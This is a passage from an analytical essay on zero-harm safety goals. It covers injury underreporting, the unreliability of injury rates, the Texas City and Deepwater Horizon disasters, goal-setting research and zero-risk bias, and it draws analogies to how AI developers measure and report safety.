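If the worker does report the cut, his supervisor can drive him to a clinic and ask the doctor to close it with adhesive strips. American rules count strips as first aid and stitches as medical treatment, so the employer may not have to record a cut closed with strips. The supervisor can also suggest that the worker hurt his hand at home, because employers only have to record work-related injuries.

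If a roofer's cut hand needs stitches, the company can still protect its lost-time rate, which counts only injuries that keep people off work, by giving him paperwork to do at a desk for a week. Light duty can be good for an injured person, who keeps earning and stays in touch with colleagues, so readers can't tell from the record alone whether the company did it for him or for its figures. People in the industry call managing treatment and duties in this way "case management", and Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists it alongside underreporting among the problems with the rate.

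The company can also give its most dangerous jobs to subcontractors, who keep their own injury records. In each of these cases, the sharp edge that cut the roofer is still there, and the people who could remove it may never hear about it.

An auditor can look for hidden injuries by checking whether more crews report zero than chance would predict. Suppose a firm has 100 crews, and insurance claims suggest that each has three recordable injuries a year on average. If injuries occur at random, the chance that a crew has none in a year is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, so about five crews should have none. If 40 crews report none, either the crews face very different risks or some of them are hiding injuries.

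Even CMAA, an American association of construction managers that advises contractors on building a zero-injury culture, concedes that a badly managed program can pressure workers to underreport, and that workers who expect blame may give inaccurate information.

### How much goes unreported

*Organizational injury rate underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) measured underreporting by 38 contractors on one large American construction site. All the contractors' workers had the same site-wide insurance, so the researchers could compare medical claims with each contractor's official injury log. Contractors whose employees rated the firm's attitude to safety as good had left 47 percent of eligible injuries out of the log, compared with 81 percent for those with poor ratings.

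Uneven underreporting is worse than a uniform undercount because it can reverse the ranking of firms. Suppose a good contractor has 100 recordable injuries and a bad one of the same size has 200. At those rates of omission, the good contractor logs 53 and the bad one logs 38. A client who chose the contractor with the lower recorded rate would hire the more dangerous firm. Likewise, a regulator who compared AI developers by their number of reported incidents could reward the least candid ones.

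Official findings on whether bonuses for low injury rates discourage workers from reporting injuries are inconclusive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in 2009 that over a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed had been pressured to undertreat workers to hide or play down an injury. In 2012 it estimated that 22 percent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. Experts told the auditors that such rewards may discourage reporting, but the auditors found only two studies that had tested this, and neither detected an effect.

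In 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, prohibited employers from using incentive schemes to penalize workers for reporting injuries. In 2018 it clarified that employers may still pay bonuses for injury-free periods if they take care not to discourage reporting, for example by also rewarding workers who point out hazards. This compromise is sensible, but the roofer's crew would still lose $10,000 under it.

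### What the recordable rate can predict

Even if everybody reported honestly, the injury rate would be a poor guide to how safe most firms are, because recordable injuries are too infrequent. A company with 500 workers and a true rate of 1 per 100 workers would average five injuries a year, with a standard deviation of √5, or about two. If it became a fifth safer, it would average four, and nobody could tell that improvement from luck in a single year.

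Hallowell and colleagues use two imaginary companies to show why injury rates are hard to compare. One has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but a direct test of the difference doesn't reach the usual standard of significance. The 95 percent intervals overlap, running from 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. Companies routinely report rates to two decimal places, but a firm would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

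The researchers then fitted statistical models to real injury records, using 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies, and checked how well each company's past rates predicted later ones. The best model matched the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, which is why they call the rate 96 to 98 percent random. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. By then a company has usually changed its managers, projects and safety program, so the rate largely reflects conditions that no longer exist.

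Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the recordable rate and deaths. Many safety managers had assumed there was one because of the "safety pyramid", an old theory that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes and occur in fixed proportions, so reducing minor accidents also reduces deaths. The researchers say their result "debunks" the use of the rate as a proxy for the risk of high-impact events.

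That is somewhat too strong. Ten companies have so few deaths that a weak link could easily go unnoticed. The paper also reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would require more than 100 million full-time employees for 15 years. "Trillion" is probably a slip for "billion", but the error weakens confidence in a paper about numerical precision. The arithmetic on confidence intervals doesn't depend on that total, and it is enough to discredit most year-to-year comparisons.

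National trends support the same conclusion. In CU Boulder's *A life-saving mission*, researchers at the university's construction safety alliance, which Hallowell directs, observe that minor injuries fell over the past decade while the rate of serious injuries and deaths stagnated. Firms may have become better at preventing small accidents without addressing the causes of large ones, or better at keeping small accidents out of the record, which is much harder to do with a death. Both explanations are reasons not to treat a falling injury rate as evidence that workers are less likely to die.

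The weakness of the injury rate also undermines earlier research. Hallowell and his co-authors admit that they repeatedly used it to decide which safety practices work best. Some of the standard advice on reducing injuries may therefore be based on firms whose low rates came from luck or from how they recorded injuries.

### Programs that learn and programs that hide

The clearest difference is in how companies treat people who report problems. Workers at the European zero companies were more likely to say that investigators looked for causes and that the company treated injured people fairly. A roofer who expects the company to fix a sharp edge, rather than question him about his carelessness, has a reason to report it.

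Financial incentives also affect what people report. A company that wants information can reward people who report hazards and near misses, and can keep injury counts out of decisions about bonuses and contracts. Hospitals have the same problem. *Targeting zero harm* (2020), a review of hospital campaigns, warns of unintended consequences when programs compare and penalize hospitals over harms that can't be measured well. This objection also applies to targets other than zero. An AI developer that adopted a numerical risk tolerance and judged its compliance by the incidents its staff chose to report would give them the same reasons not to report.

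Some firms now check safeguards directly instead of waiting for injuries. *Alternatives to TRIR*, the Colorado-based CSRA's list of replacements for the recordable rate, includes the "high-energy control assessment". An inspector looks for hazards with enough energy to kill someone, such as a suspended load or a deep trench, and records how many have a control that would work even if a worker made a mistake. A site can produce hundreds of these observations in a year without anyone getting hurt, so the figure is far less subject to luck. Firms could also game this measure by tidying up before inspections or overlooking the hardest hazards, which is a reason to have outsiders do some of the inspecting. The method works only for hazards people already know how to recognize.

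Outsiders can look for underreporting by comparing injuries that are easy to hide with injuries that are hard to hide. Suppose a plant's minor injury reports fall from 40 a year to 10 while broken bones stay at about four. The drop probably reflects unreported injuries rather than safer work. A plant that has just stopped punishing people for reporting should show more minor injury reports but no more broken bones. If its managers have promised the board a falling injury count, they will appear to have failed in the first year of honest reporting.

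## Disasters at firms with good injury records

A plant that is about to explode can have a low and accurate injury count, because most injuries come from falls, lifting and driving, while explosions come from corroded pipes, faulty gauges and overfilled tanks. Engineers call the prevention of fires, explosions and large releases of hazardous material "process safety", and a firm can be bad at it while steadily reducing everyday injuries. BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, belonged to companies that were proud of their injury rates.

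### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. According to a 2007 report by the US Chemical Safety Board, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

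When the tower overflowed, relief valves sent the liquid to a 1950s-design vent stack. Nobody had ever connected the stack to a flare, which would have burned off the vapor safely. The liquid shot out of the top and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited, probably when a nearby pickup truck backfired. Fifteen people died, all of them contractors working in or near office trailers. BP had put trailers as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

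BP had a zero-harm goal, "no accidents, no harm to people", which covers explosions as well as minor injuries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that through 2005 the only safety measures in the performance contracts of BP's senior refining managers were the recordable injury rate and the rate of severe vehicle accidents. Refinery workers' bonuses also depended partly on injury rates. BP set no comparable targets for process safety.

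BP had good reason to concentrate on everyday accidents, since 70 percent of the deaths among its employees and contractors in 2003 were driving-related. The panel did not criticize this work, but it found that BP had neglected process safety and had mistaken better injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control.

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the company's head of refining that they had a "best ever" recordable injury rate. BP's version of that rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, so the three deaths there in 2004 raised it no more than three cuts that needed stitches would have. BP's executives considered stepping in at the refinery but decided not to because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

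Process safety got worse over the same period. Leaks and other unplanned releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery's completion rate for process safety tasks, such as repairs ordered after an audit, fell from 95 percent to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33 percent of the actions investigators recommended after process safety incidents.

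The stack had already released flammable material eight times, and the refinery investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and nobody reported it.

Many people at the refinery expected a disaster. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

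Better indicators alone might not have prevented the disaster, since so much information was already available. BP's refining executives ordered a 25 percent budget cut for 2005, and when the refinery's head asked for more money, they restored less than half of the cut. The Chemical Safety Board's report also criticizes years of cost-cutting, a training department that had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and a schedule that had operators working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The low injury rate contributed to the disaster by giving executives a reason not to intervene.

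The Occupational Safety and Health Administration made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so it paid less attention to places where disasters were rare but could kill many people. A regulator that chose which AI developers to inspect by counting complaints about their products could also miss the most dangerous developers.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

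Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. By the usual account, the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury.

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up the well. The crew closed the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed. But some of the oil and gas had already passed the valves, and it ignited on the rig (Chemical Safety Board, 2016). An emergency system designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well then failed. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees.

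Six weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, oil and gas flowed up the Macondo well for 33 minutes before anyone noticed. BP did nothing about the slow response, according to federal findings in the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). Transocean had also narrowly avoided a disaster in the North Sea but had not fully shared the lessons with crews elsewhere. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) reports that nobody acted on evidence, available before the accident, that valves inside the well had probably failed to seal.

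None of this would appear in an injury rate. Donald Winter, who chaired the National Academy of Engineering's investigation, told Insurance Journal (2012) that reducing lost time and checking workers' boots "really doesn't have much to do with system safety". Yet federal regulators had given both BP and Transocean awards for their safety programs.

Transocean then paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010. Its stated vision was "an incident-free workplace", and a quarter of each executive's target bonus depended on safety. Transocean (2011) explained the calculation in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Half of the safety score came from the recordable injury rate, which was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73. The other half came from a "potential severity rate", which scored each incident by how bad it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.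 That rate was 35.4, better than the target of 38.0.

The explosion could have had little effect on this score. Suppose Transocean's employees worked 40 million hours that year (an invented figure). Nine deaths at 30 points each make 270 points, which would add 1.35 to the rate per 200,000 hours. The explosion would then account for less than 4 percent of the final score, and a small drop in minor incidents across the fleet would have offset that.

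Transocean told shareholders that 2010 was its best year for safety. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, wrote that the company's statistics ignored that year's deaths. By Transocean's account, its formulas did count deaths, but as a few more entries in a fleet-wide total.

The formula alone would have paid executives 115 percent of their target for safety. The board's pay committee cancelled the injury-rate half because of the deaths but paid the severity half, so executives received 67.4 percent of the target. For the chief executive, whose target bonus equaled his $900,000 salary, the safety part came to about $150,000. The year before, the committee had cancelled executives' entire bonuses after deaths in four regions. Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after widespread press coverage, the executives said they would give their 2010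 safety bonuses to the victims' families.

Transocean aimed to cut its injury rate by 5 percent from the previous year, the kind of modest numerical goal that people often propose instead of zero. The more realistic target didn't help, because the injury rate had almost nothing to do with blowouts. An AI developer that replaced a zero aim with a numerical limit would gain just as little if the limit applied only to common, minor harms.

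### What the investigations leave out

Investigators study companies that have had disasters, so their reports can't show how often a good injury record is misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 refineries have good injury records and 100 have bad ones, and that over ten years nine of those with good records and two of those with bad records explode. A refinery with a bad record was twice as likely to explode (2 percent against 1 percent), but investigators would find good records at nine of the eleven that exploded and might conclude that the records are worthless.

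The same problem affects warnings such as overdue repairs, which look damning after an explosion but may be common at refineries that never explode. The Baker Panel offers a partial check because it examined all five of BP's American refineries, not just Texas City. It found apparent complacency about serious process safety risks at every one. Five refineries with the same owner are too few to show whether the other four had been lucky or whether a refinery can run for a long time with these weaknesses before a disaster.

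The two disasters prove that a company can have a good injury record and still be in great danger. To find out whether minor accidents usually predict deaths, researchers need data on firms or industries chosen for reasons other than a disaster.

### Minor accidents and deaths

Critics of zero-harm programs often cite two studies in which deaths tended to be more common when minor accidents were less common. One of them, *Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998), compared the rates of fatal and recorded non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction between 1977 and 1991 and found a strong negative correlation.

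Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, compared American airlines in the 1990s. They measured the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die, which is

Q = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

where N is the number of flights and each x is the share of passengers who died on that flight. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. Airlines with more non-fatal accidents and incidents tended to have a slightly lower Q, though the correlation was weak.

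Neither study shows that minor accidents protect anyone. The Finnish study covers one industry over fifteen years, during which other things also changed. If firms became more willing to record injuries while scaffolding and cranes became safer, recorded accidents would rise as deaths fell, even if the actual number of injuries stayed the same. Likewise, an airline that reports more incidents may be more candid rather than more accident-prone.

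Chance is a bigger problem for the airline study, because fatal crashes are so rare. Among equally safe airlines that average one fatal crash per study period, about 37 percent would have none in a given period, 37 percent would have one, and 26 percent would have two or more. Their death rates would look very different, and a couple of crashes could determine whether the correlation was positive or negative.

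Hallowell and colleagues also found no link between recordable injuries and deaths. Three studies have now failed to find the expected relationship, so it is hard to defend the "safety pyramid" as a general law that fewer minor accidents mean fewer deaths. But the relationship may still hold where small and large accidents have the same causes. A tired driver might dent a bumper or kill a pedestrian, so a company that reduces its minor collisions may well reduce its road deaths. A worker's cut hand and an overfilled tower have no such shared cause. Likewise, fewer offensive answers from a chatbot would be evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe only if the same weakness could cause both an offensive answer and a catastrophe.

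### How little a clean record rules out

A company could ignore injuries and point out that it has never had a disaster. But this is weak evidence too, as the earlier example of two refineries showed, and a simple rule gives its limits. At 95 percent confidence, n years without a disaster rule out only those annual probabilities p that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. The boundary is where

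(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

When a disaster has not occurred in n years, the statistical rule of three puts the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its annual probability at about 3/n. For ten clean years the limit is 30 percent, or 26 percent by the exact formula, so the annual chance of disaster could still be about one in four. The exact formula gives a limit of 35 percent after seven years without a blowout, and 95 percent after an AI model has been used for one year without a catastrophe.

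A record without disasters is some evidence that a plant is safe, but it should raise confidence very slowly. Suppose an inspector thinks a plant is equally likely to be safe, with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, or dangerous, with a one in 50 chance. A safe plant has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and a dangerous one has an 82 percent chance. After ten years without a disaster, the inspector should raise the probability that the plant is safe from 50 percent to only about 55 percent.

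A hundred similar refineries would together accumulate 3,000 refinery-years in three decades. If none of them exploded, that would be enough to show an average annual risk below one in 1,000, but one refinery could still be much more dangerous than the rest. A refinery's risk can also change over time. The equipment at Texas City was deteriorating, so the refinery's quiet years in the 1990s were poor evidence about its risk in 2005.

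A long period without an accident can increase the danger. The Baker Panel warned that it can make people complacent, and that "people can forget to be afraid". Cheryl MacKenzie, who led the Chemical Safety Board's Macondo investigation, said in ISHN's *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf* that years without an incident don't rule out a catastrophe tomorrow.

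### What the companies could have watched

A disaster usually requires several safeguards to fail together, and each fails alone much more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tower's gauge and alarm each fail in one startup in 20, and the operators miss the problem one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the tower overflows once in 4,000 startups. That rate is too low to measure by waiting for overflows, but a few dozen tests would reveal a gauge that fails one time in 20.

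Safeguards may not fail independently. At Texas City, supervisors went ahead with the startup even though workers had already reported faults in the tower's level gauge, a backup viewing glass and a pressure valve. A refinery that leaves one instrument broken will probably leave others broken too, so the real chance of disaster can be far higher than multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. Overdue maintenance is therefore worth tracking even when each fault looks minor.

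The Chemical Safety Board recommends using both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. Leading indicators, such as on-time inspections and completed repairs, show whether people are maintaining the safeguards. Lagging indicators, such as leaks and near misses, show that a safeguard has failed. BP could have held its executives accountable for the 607 releases and the unfinished repairs at Texas City. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP and Transocean could have tracked how quickly crews noticed oil or gas entering a well, and the 33-minute delay would have stood out as a serious failure. The Chemical Safety Board (2025) counts standards for process safety indicators among the changes the industry has made since Texas City.

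Companies can also get these indicators wrong. Texas City had what consultants called a "check the box" mentality. Staff ticked off a safety analysis for the trailers without properly studying the hazard, and marked startup steps as complete when nobody had done them. A manager whose bonus depends on finished paperwork may get more paperwork done but no more maintenance. It is harder to fake a test in which someone raises the liquid level and checks whether the alarm sounds.

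Near misses are also easy to misread. Eight earlier releases from the Texas City stack had not led to a disaster like the one in 2005. By the same formula, with releases in place of years, the chance that the next release would cause a disaster could still have been as high as 31 percent, but a manager could have concluded from this record that such releases were harmless.

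## What goal-setting studies say about aiming at zero

Supporters of zero aims can accept that some firms hide injuries and misread clean records, and still think the aim is worthwhile because people try harder when they refuse to accept any deaths. Critics answer that people give up on goals they can't reach. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how a goal's difficulty affects effort, but hardly any used a goal of zero.

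### Why harder goals raise effort

People with a specific, difficult goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, usually do better than people told only to do their best. This is the best-known finding of goal-setting research, and it comes from a 1990 review of nearly 400 studies by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. The studies covered tasks as different as anagrams, sit-ups, sewing and welding (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004, *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*). A salesperson told to do her best can decide after 20 subscriptions that she has done it, but one who needs 50 has a reason to keep going.

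Setting a goal has a modest benefit. In a later analysis of randomized trials, the average benefit was about a third of a standard deviation, so the typical person with a goal did better than about 63 percent of people without one.

Harder goals help only when people can do the task, are committed to the goal, and get feedback on their progress. The benefit also shrinks when a task is complex, because people pursuing a difficult result may stop experimenting with better methods. When people don't yet know how to do something, Latham and his colleagues recommend a learning goal, such as finding five ways to do it, rather than a goal for results.

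Sweden's first interim target, a maximum of 270 road deaths in 2007, did not meet the commitment condition. Officials chose the number without consulting or getting commitments from the organizations that would have to meet it, according to Trafikverket's *Management by objectives*. An evaluation found that Sweden missed the target mainly because it had carried out too few effective measures.

Most of this research concerns individuals, but there is some evidence that goals also work for road authorities. Rune Elvik, who warned about the cost of Vision Zero, compared Norwegian counties in the 1980s. Counties with numerical targets cut their accident rates more than those without, and those with the most ambitious targets cut them the most. Wong and colleagues (2006) examined 14 countries between 1981 and 1999 and found that road deaths fell after governments adopted numerical targets.

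Neither study shows that the targets caused the improvement. A county already serious about safety may be more likely to choose an ambitious target, and a country may adopt one after an unusually bad year, which would probably be followed by fewer deaths anyway. Sweden adopted its zero aim only in 1997, so these studies are evidence for ambitious numerical targets more than for zero.

### Whether an impossible goal discourages people

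Robert Long, an Australian safety consultant and a fierce critic of zero-harm goals, argued in 2012 that absolute goals break the first rule of goal setting, which is that people must be able to achieve them. In his view, talk of zero harm "primes workers for failure". He said workers know somebody will get hurt eventually, so they become frustrated and cynical and put in less effort. He also objected that zero is an avoidance goal, which tells people what to prevent instead of what to achieve.

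The second objection is weak, since anyone can reword "nobody gets hurt" as "everybody goes home healthy". The first is more plausible, because Locke and Latham also expect effort to fall when people are no longer committed to a goal. But Long offers little direct evidence that the word "zero" has this effect on workers, and psychologists have failed to reproduce many of the best-known experiments on priming.

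In one of Locke's own experiments, the correlation between a goal's difficulty and people's performance was 0.82 for goals within their ability but only 0.11 for impossible ones, according to *Locke and Latham's Five-Principle Framework for Goal Setting*, a page on the business website Strategic Management Insight. The near-zero correlation means only that making an impossible goal even harder made little difference to performance. It doesn't show that impossible goals discourage people. If people had given up more as the goal got further away, the correlation would have been negative. However, people who keep trying in a short experiment might not keep trying for twenty years.

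Philosophers have questioned Long's rule itself. *Vision Zero - Is it irrational?* (Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson, 2007) checked the Swedish policy against criteria for rational goals and concluded that it was not irrational. The paper argues that a goal doesn't have to be achievable, as long as people can get closer to it. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008), a cautious defense of unreachable goals, discusses the objection that they are no use for choosing what to do. But a town that will never reach zero road deaths can still work out that a roundabout would bring it closer than traffic lights would.

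This is a good answer to the charge that aiming at zero is irrational, but it doesn't show whether the goal motivates anyone. A road engineer could agree that zero can be approached and still be discouraged by missing it every year.

In 2005 Roos and Nyberg, of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, published interviews with 20 Swedish municipal politicians responsible for road safety. Most thought Vision Zero was important but unrealistic. A few said a vision nobody could achieve was meaningless, while others said zero was the only morally acceptable goal. These interviews are evidence that people can support a goal of zero without believing it is achievable. But it is easy to express support for a goal, and the interviews don't show whether the politicians who called Vision Zero important spent more on safer streets.

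Elvebakk and Steiro (2009) interviewed politicians, road officials, police and campaigners about Norway's version of Vision Zero and found that they had no shared understanding of it. Some concentrated on ethics and others on practical measures, and each was fairly free to define it for themselves. Langeland (2009), also writing about Norway, thought the people involved benefited from keeping the goal abstract, because it let them avoid arguments about what they would have to give up. At an AI company, safety researchers might similarly take "zero catastrophic risk" as a reason to delay a model, while sales staff take it as a description of the model they are already selling.

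### What stretch goals do to results

In management, a "stretch goal" is one that people can't reach with their existing methods. Jack Welch introduced such goals at General Electric in the 1980s, hoping they would force employees to think of new methods. Vision Zero's supporters make the same argument about road engineers.

The usual evidence for stretch goals is a list of companies that succeeded with them, which leaves out those that failed. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports a fairer test, which used a computer simulation of a start-up airline. Players ordered aircraft, hired staff and set fares over ten simulated years. The researchers randomly gave some players a moderate profit goal, which half of earlier players had reached, and others a stretch goal, which only the top tenth had reached. They ran the experiment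 once with 39 teams of managers and once with 59 students playing alone.

Stretch goals produced no statistically significant gain in either experiment, but they made the results much more uneven. Among the students, the standard deviation of profits was $527 million with stretch goals and $115 million with moderate ones. Among the managers, it was $219 million and $113 million. The median team of managers made $6 million with a stretch goal and more than $100 million with a moderate one.

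Students with stretch goals averaged $362 million in profit, against $149 million for the others, because a few of them did extremely well. The test that found no difference in the averages was designed to reduce the influence of extreme results. The experiments were also small, so they don't show that stretch goals fail.

An investor who owned shares in thirty such airlines might welcome the stretch goals, because a few huge successes could pay for many failures. But twenty-nine unusually safe refineries don't make up for one that explodes. Gary and colleagues measured profit, so their result doesn't show that ambitious safety goals make safety more uneven. It is still a reason to check the worst-performing plants as well as the average.

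The students' attitudes also changed in a way that supports Long. Both groups began about equally committed to their goals, at 5.4 and 5.8 on a ten-point scale. Before the third round, commitment had fallen to 4.0 among students with stretch goals and risen to 6.1 among the rest. Students with stretch goals also became more willing to take risks, rating their willingness at 6.2 compared with 4.4.

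Yet the students who lost faith in the stretch goal may still have aimed higher than the others. Gary and colleagues estimated that they were privately aiming for about $438 million, compared with $117 million for students with moderate goals. The estimate is partly circular, because it was calculated from the assigned goal, the student's commitment and past profits. But it shows how both sides could be right, since people might lose much of their commitment to an unreachable goal and still aim higher because of it.

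### Goals that tempt people to lie

Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether goals make people misreport their results even when no money depends on reaching the goal. They gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from seven letters. They told one group to do its best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, which only about one in ten people had managed in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal, and its members kept $2 each time they reached it.

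The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate boxes, so lying seemed safe. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match the claims to the work without knowing anyone's name.

| Group | Valid words per round | False claims, as a share of rounds missed |
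|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 5.46 | 3% |
| Goal only | 5.83 | 8% |
| Goal and money | 6.17 | 13% |

The differences in the number of words could be due to chance, but both groups with goals made significantly more false claims than the group without one. An employer who stopped paying bonuses for low injury counts would therefore probably get more honest reports, but some people would still hide injuries to avoid admitting they had missed the goal. The students were honest about most of their failures, and their lies hurt nobody. A supervisor who hides an injury may leave a dangerous machine running, which might make him more reluctant to lie, but he also has more to lose by telling the truth.

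People were especially likely to lie when they fell just short of a goal. At a work site, the injury people are most tempted to hide is therefore the one that first puts the site over its target. That is the eleventh injury of the year if the target is ten, but the first if the target is zero, and the first injury may also be the first sign of a new hazard.

Paying people for hitting a target seems to encourage more cheating than other kinds of performance pay. In a later experiment, people paid this way cheated significantly more than people who were paid for each word they made or who competed for prizes for the best performance. One word can decide whether someone with a target gets paid at all, while it makes little difference to someone paid by the word.

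Setting high goals repeatedly may lead to more cheating. David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez (2014) gave 159 undergraduates a series of paid tasks with high, low, rising, falling or do-your-best goals. More students cheated when they had high goals, and the effect grew with the number of high goals in a row, according to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*. A workplace that sets a new zero target every January resembles the series of high goals. Welsh and Ordóñez thought that the constant pressure wore down people's self-control. That explanation is doubtful, because a large attempt to replicate earlier research on depleted self-control found little sign of the effect. Students could instead have cheated more because they were tired of failing.

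Targets well above zero can have the same effect. The US veterans' health service wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days, and W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) describes how its leaders responded with a fake waiting list. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued that researchers had overstated the benefits of goals and ignored systematic harm. Locke and Latham replied that their critics relied too much on anecdotes. That objection is fair for scandals like this one, which can't show how often targets lead to fraud, but it doesn't apply to the word experiment.

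### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

The most famous success of a zero aim was at the aluminum company Alcoa. When Paul O'Neill became chief executive in 1987, he told investors that his priority was worker safety and that he intended to reach zero injuries. According to the usual account, which Charles Duhigg popularized in *The Power of Habit* (2012), injuries that made workers miss work then fell from 1.86 per 100 workers a year to about 0.2 by 2000. That is an 89 percent fall, or roughly 16 percent a year.

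O'Neill changed much more than the slogan. The head of a business unit had to tell him about any such injury within 24 hours and present a plan to stop it from happening again. To meet that deadline, unit heads needed to hear quickly from plant managers, who needed to hear from supervisors and workers. O'Neill also gave workers his home telephone number so they could call him if managers ignored a hazard. After a young worker died trying to clear a jammed machine, O'Neill told his executives that he and they had killed the man.

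He also punished people for hiding harm. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive after learning that fumes had made workers ill at a Mexican plant and that managers had not told headquarters. A manager at Alcoa could face worse consequences for concealing an injury than for the injury itself, whereas a roofer whose crew loses $10,000 if he reports a cut has a reason to hide it.

Chance can't explain the fall in Alcoa's rate, because the company had tens of thousands of workers and the rate was based on hundreds of injuries a year. But across American private industry, the rate of injuries and illnesses that kept people off work fell too, by about 40 percent between 1992 and 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Alcoa's rate was also a lost-time rate, which a company can reduce by giving injured people light duties. And Alcoa is only one company, which became famous because it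 succeeded.

Alcoa probably did become much safer, since its managers took concrete steps that should prevent injuries. It is less clear how much the zero aim contributed, because O'Neill might have demanded the same reports with a goal of halving injuries. But that goal would have let a manager treat some injuries as within the target, and O'Neill's rule that every injury needed an explanation follows more naturally from a goal of zero. An AI developer copying Alcoa would need a similar rule more than the slogan. For example, its chief executive could demand to hear within a day whenever a model got around a safeguard, along with a plan to fix the cause.

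### Overpaying to remove the last of a risk

A zero target can also distort decisions about which risks to reduce. Zero-risk bias is the tendency to prefer removing one risk completely over reducing total risk by more.

In an early experiment, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) asked shoppers how much extra they would pay for household chemicals that were less likely to injure them. The shoppers would pay more for a reduction that took the risk to zero than for an equally large reduction that left some risk.

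Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two hazardous waste sites. One site caused eight cases of cancer a year and the other caused four. Two plans prevented six cases a year without fully cleaning up either site. The third prevented only five but eliminated all four cases at the second site. Although this plan prevented the fewest cancers, 42 percent of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

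The cost can be much larger than one case of cancer. Suppose a company can afford only one of two safety projects, and either accident would kill 1,000 people. The first project cuts the annual chance of one accident from 1 in 10,000 to nothing. The second cuts the chance of the other from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The expected number of deaths each project averts per year is the reduction in probability times the number of deaths:

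First project: (0.0001 − 0) × 1,000 = 0.1

Second project: (0.01 − 0.005) × 1,000 = 5

The second project prevents 50 times as many deaths as the first, even though it leaves a risk of 1 in 200 and the first leaves none. But a manager who wants to announce that she has eliminated a hazard would choose the first project.

There are sometimes good reasons to choose it anyway. The calculation assumes the two accidents are equally bad. If the first would kill more than 50,000 people, the first project would avert more expected deaths. This matters for AI because some feared harms are far larger than others. Removing a hazard also saves the cost of guarding against it, such as the cost of inspecting a tank.

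The estimate of 1 in 10,000 may also be wrong. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 20, the average risk is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0051

which makes the two projects about equally good. Estimates of rare AI disasters could easily be wrong by this much, so a preference for removing a hazard altogether isn't always a bias. But the same uncertainty applies to the second accident, which could also be more likely than the company thinks.

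### When zero motivates and when it misdirects

A goal of zero is most likely to motivate people who are falling short of it, know ways to get closer and can see whether their efforts are working. A national road agency with 200 deaths a year is in this position, and so was Alcoa. Both could also judge progress by measures other than reaching zero, so missing it didn't make the year's work a failure.

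An AI developer that has never caused a catastrophe is already at zero, so the goal gives its staff little reason to try harder. The goal is also unlikely to discourage them in the way Long describes. They are more likely to meet it every year without changing what they do, until a catastrophe happens.

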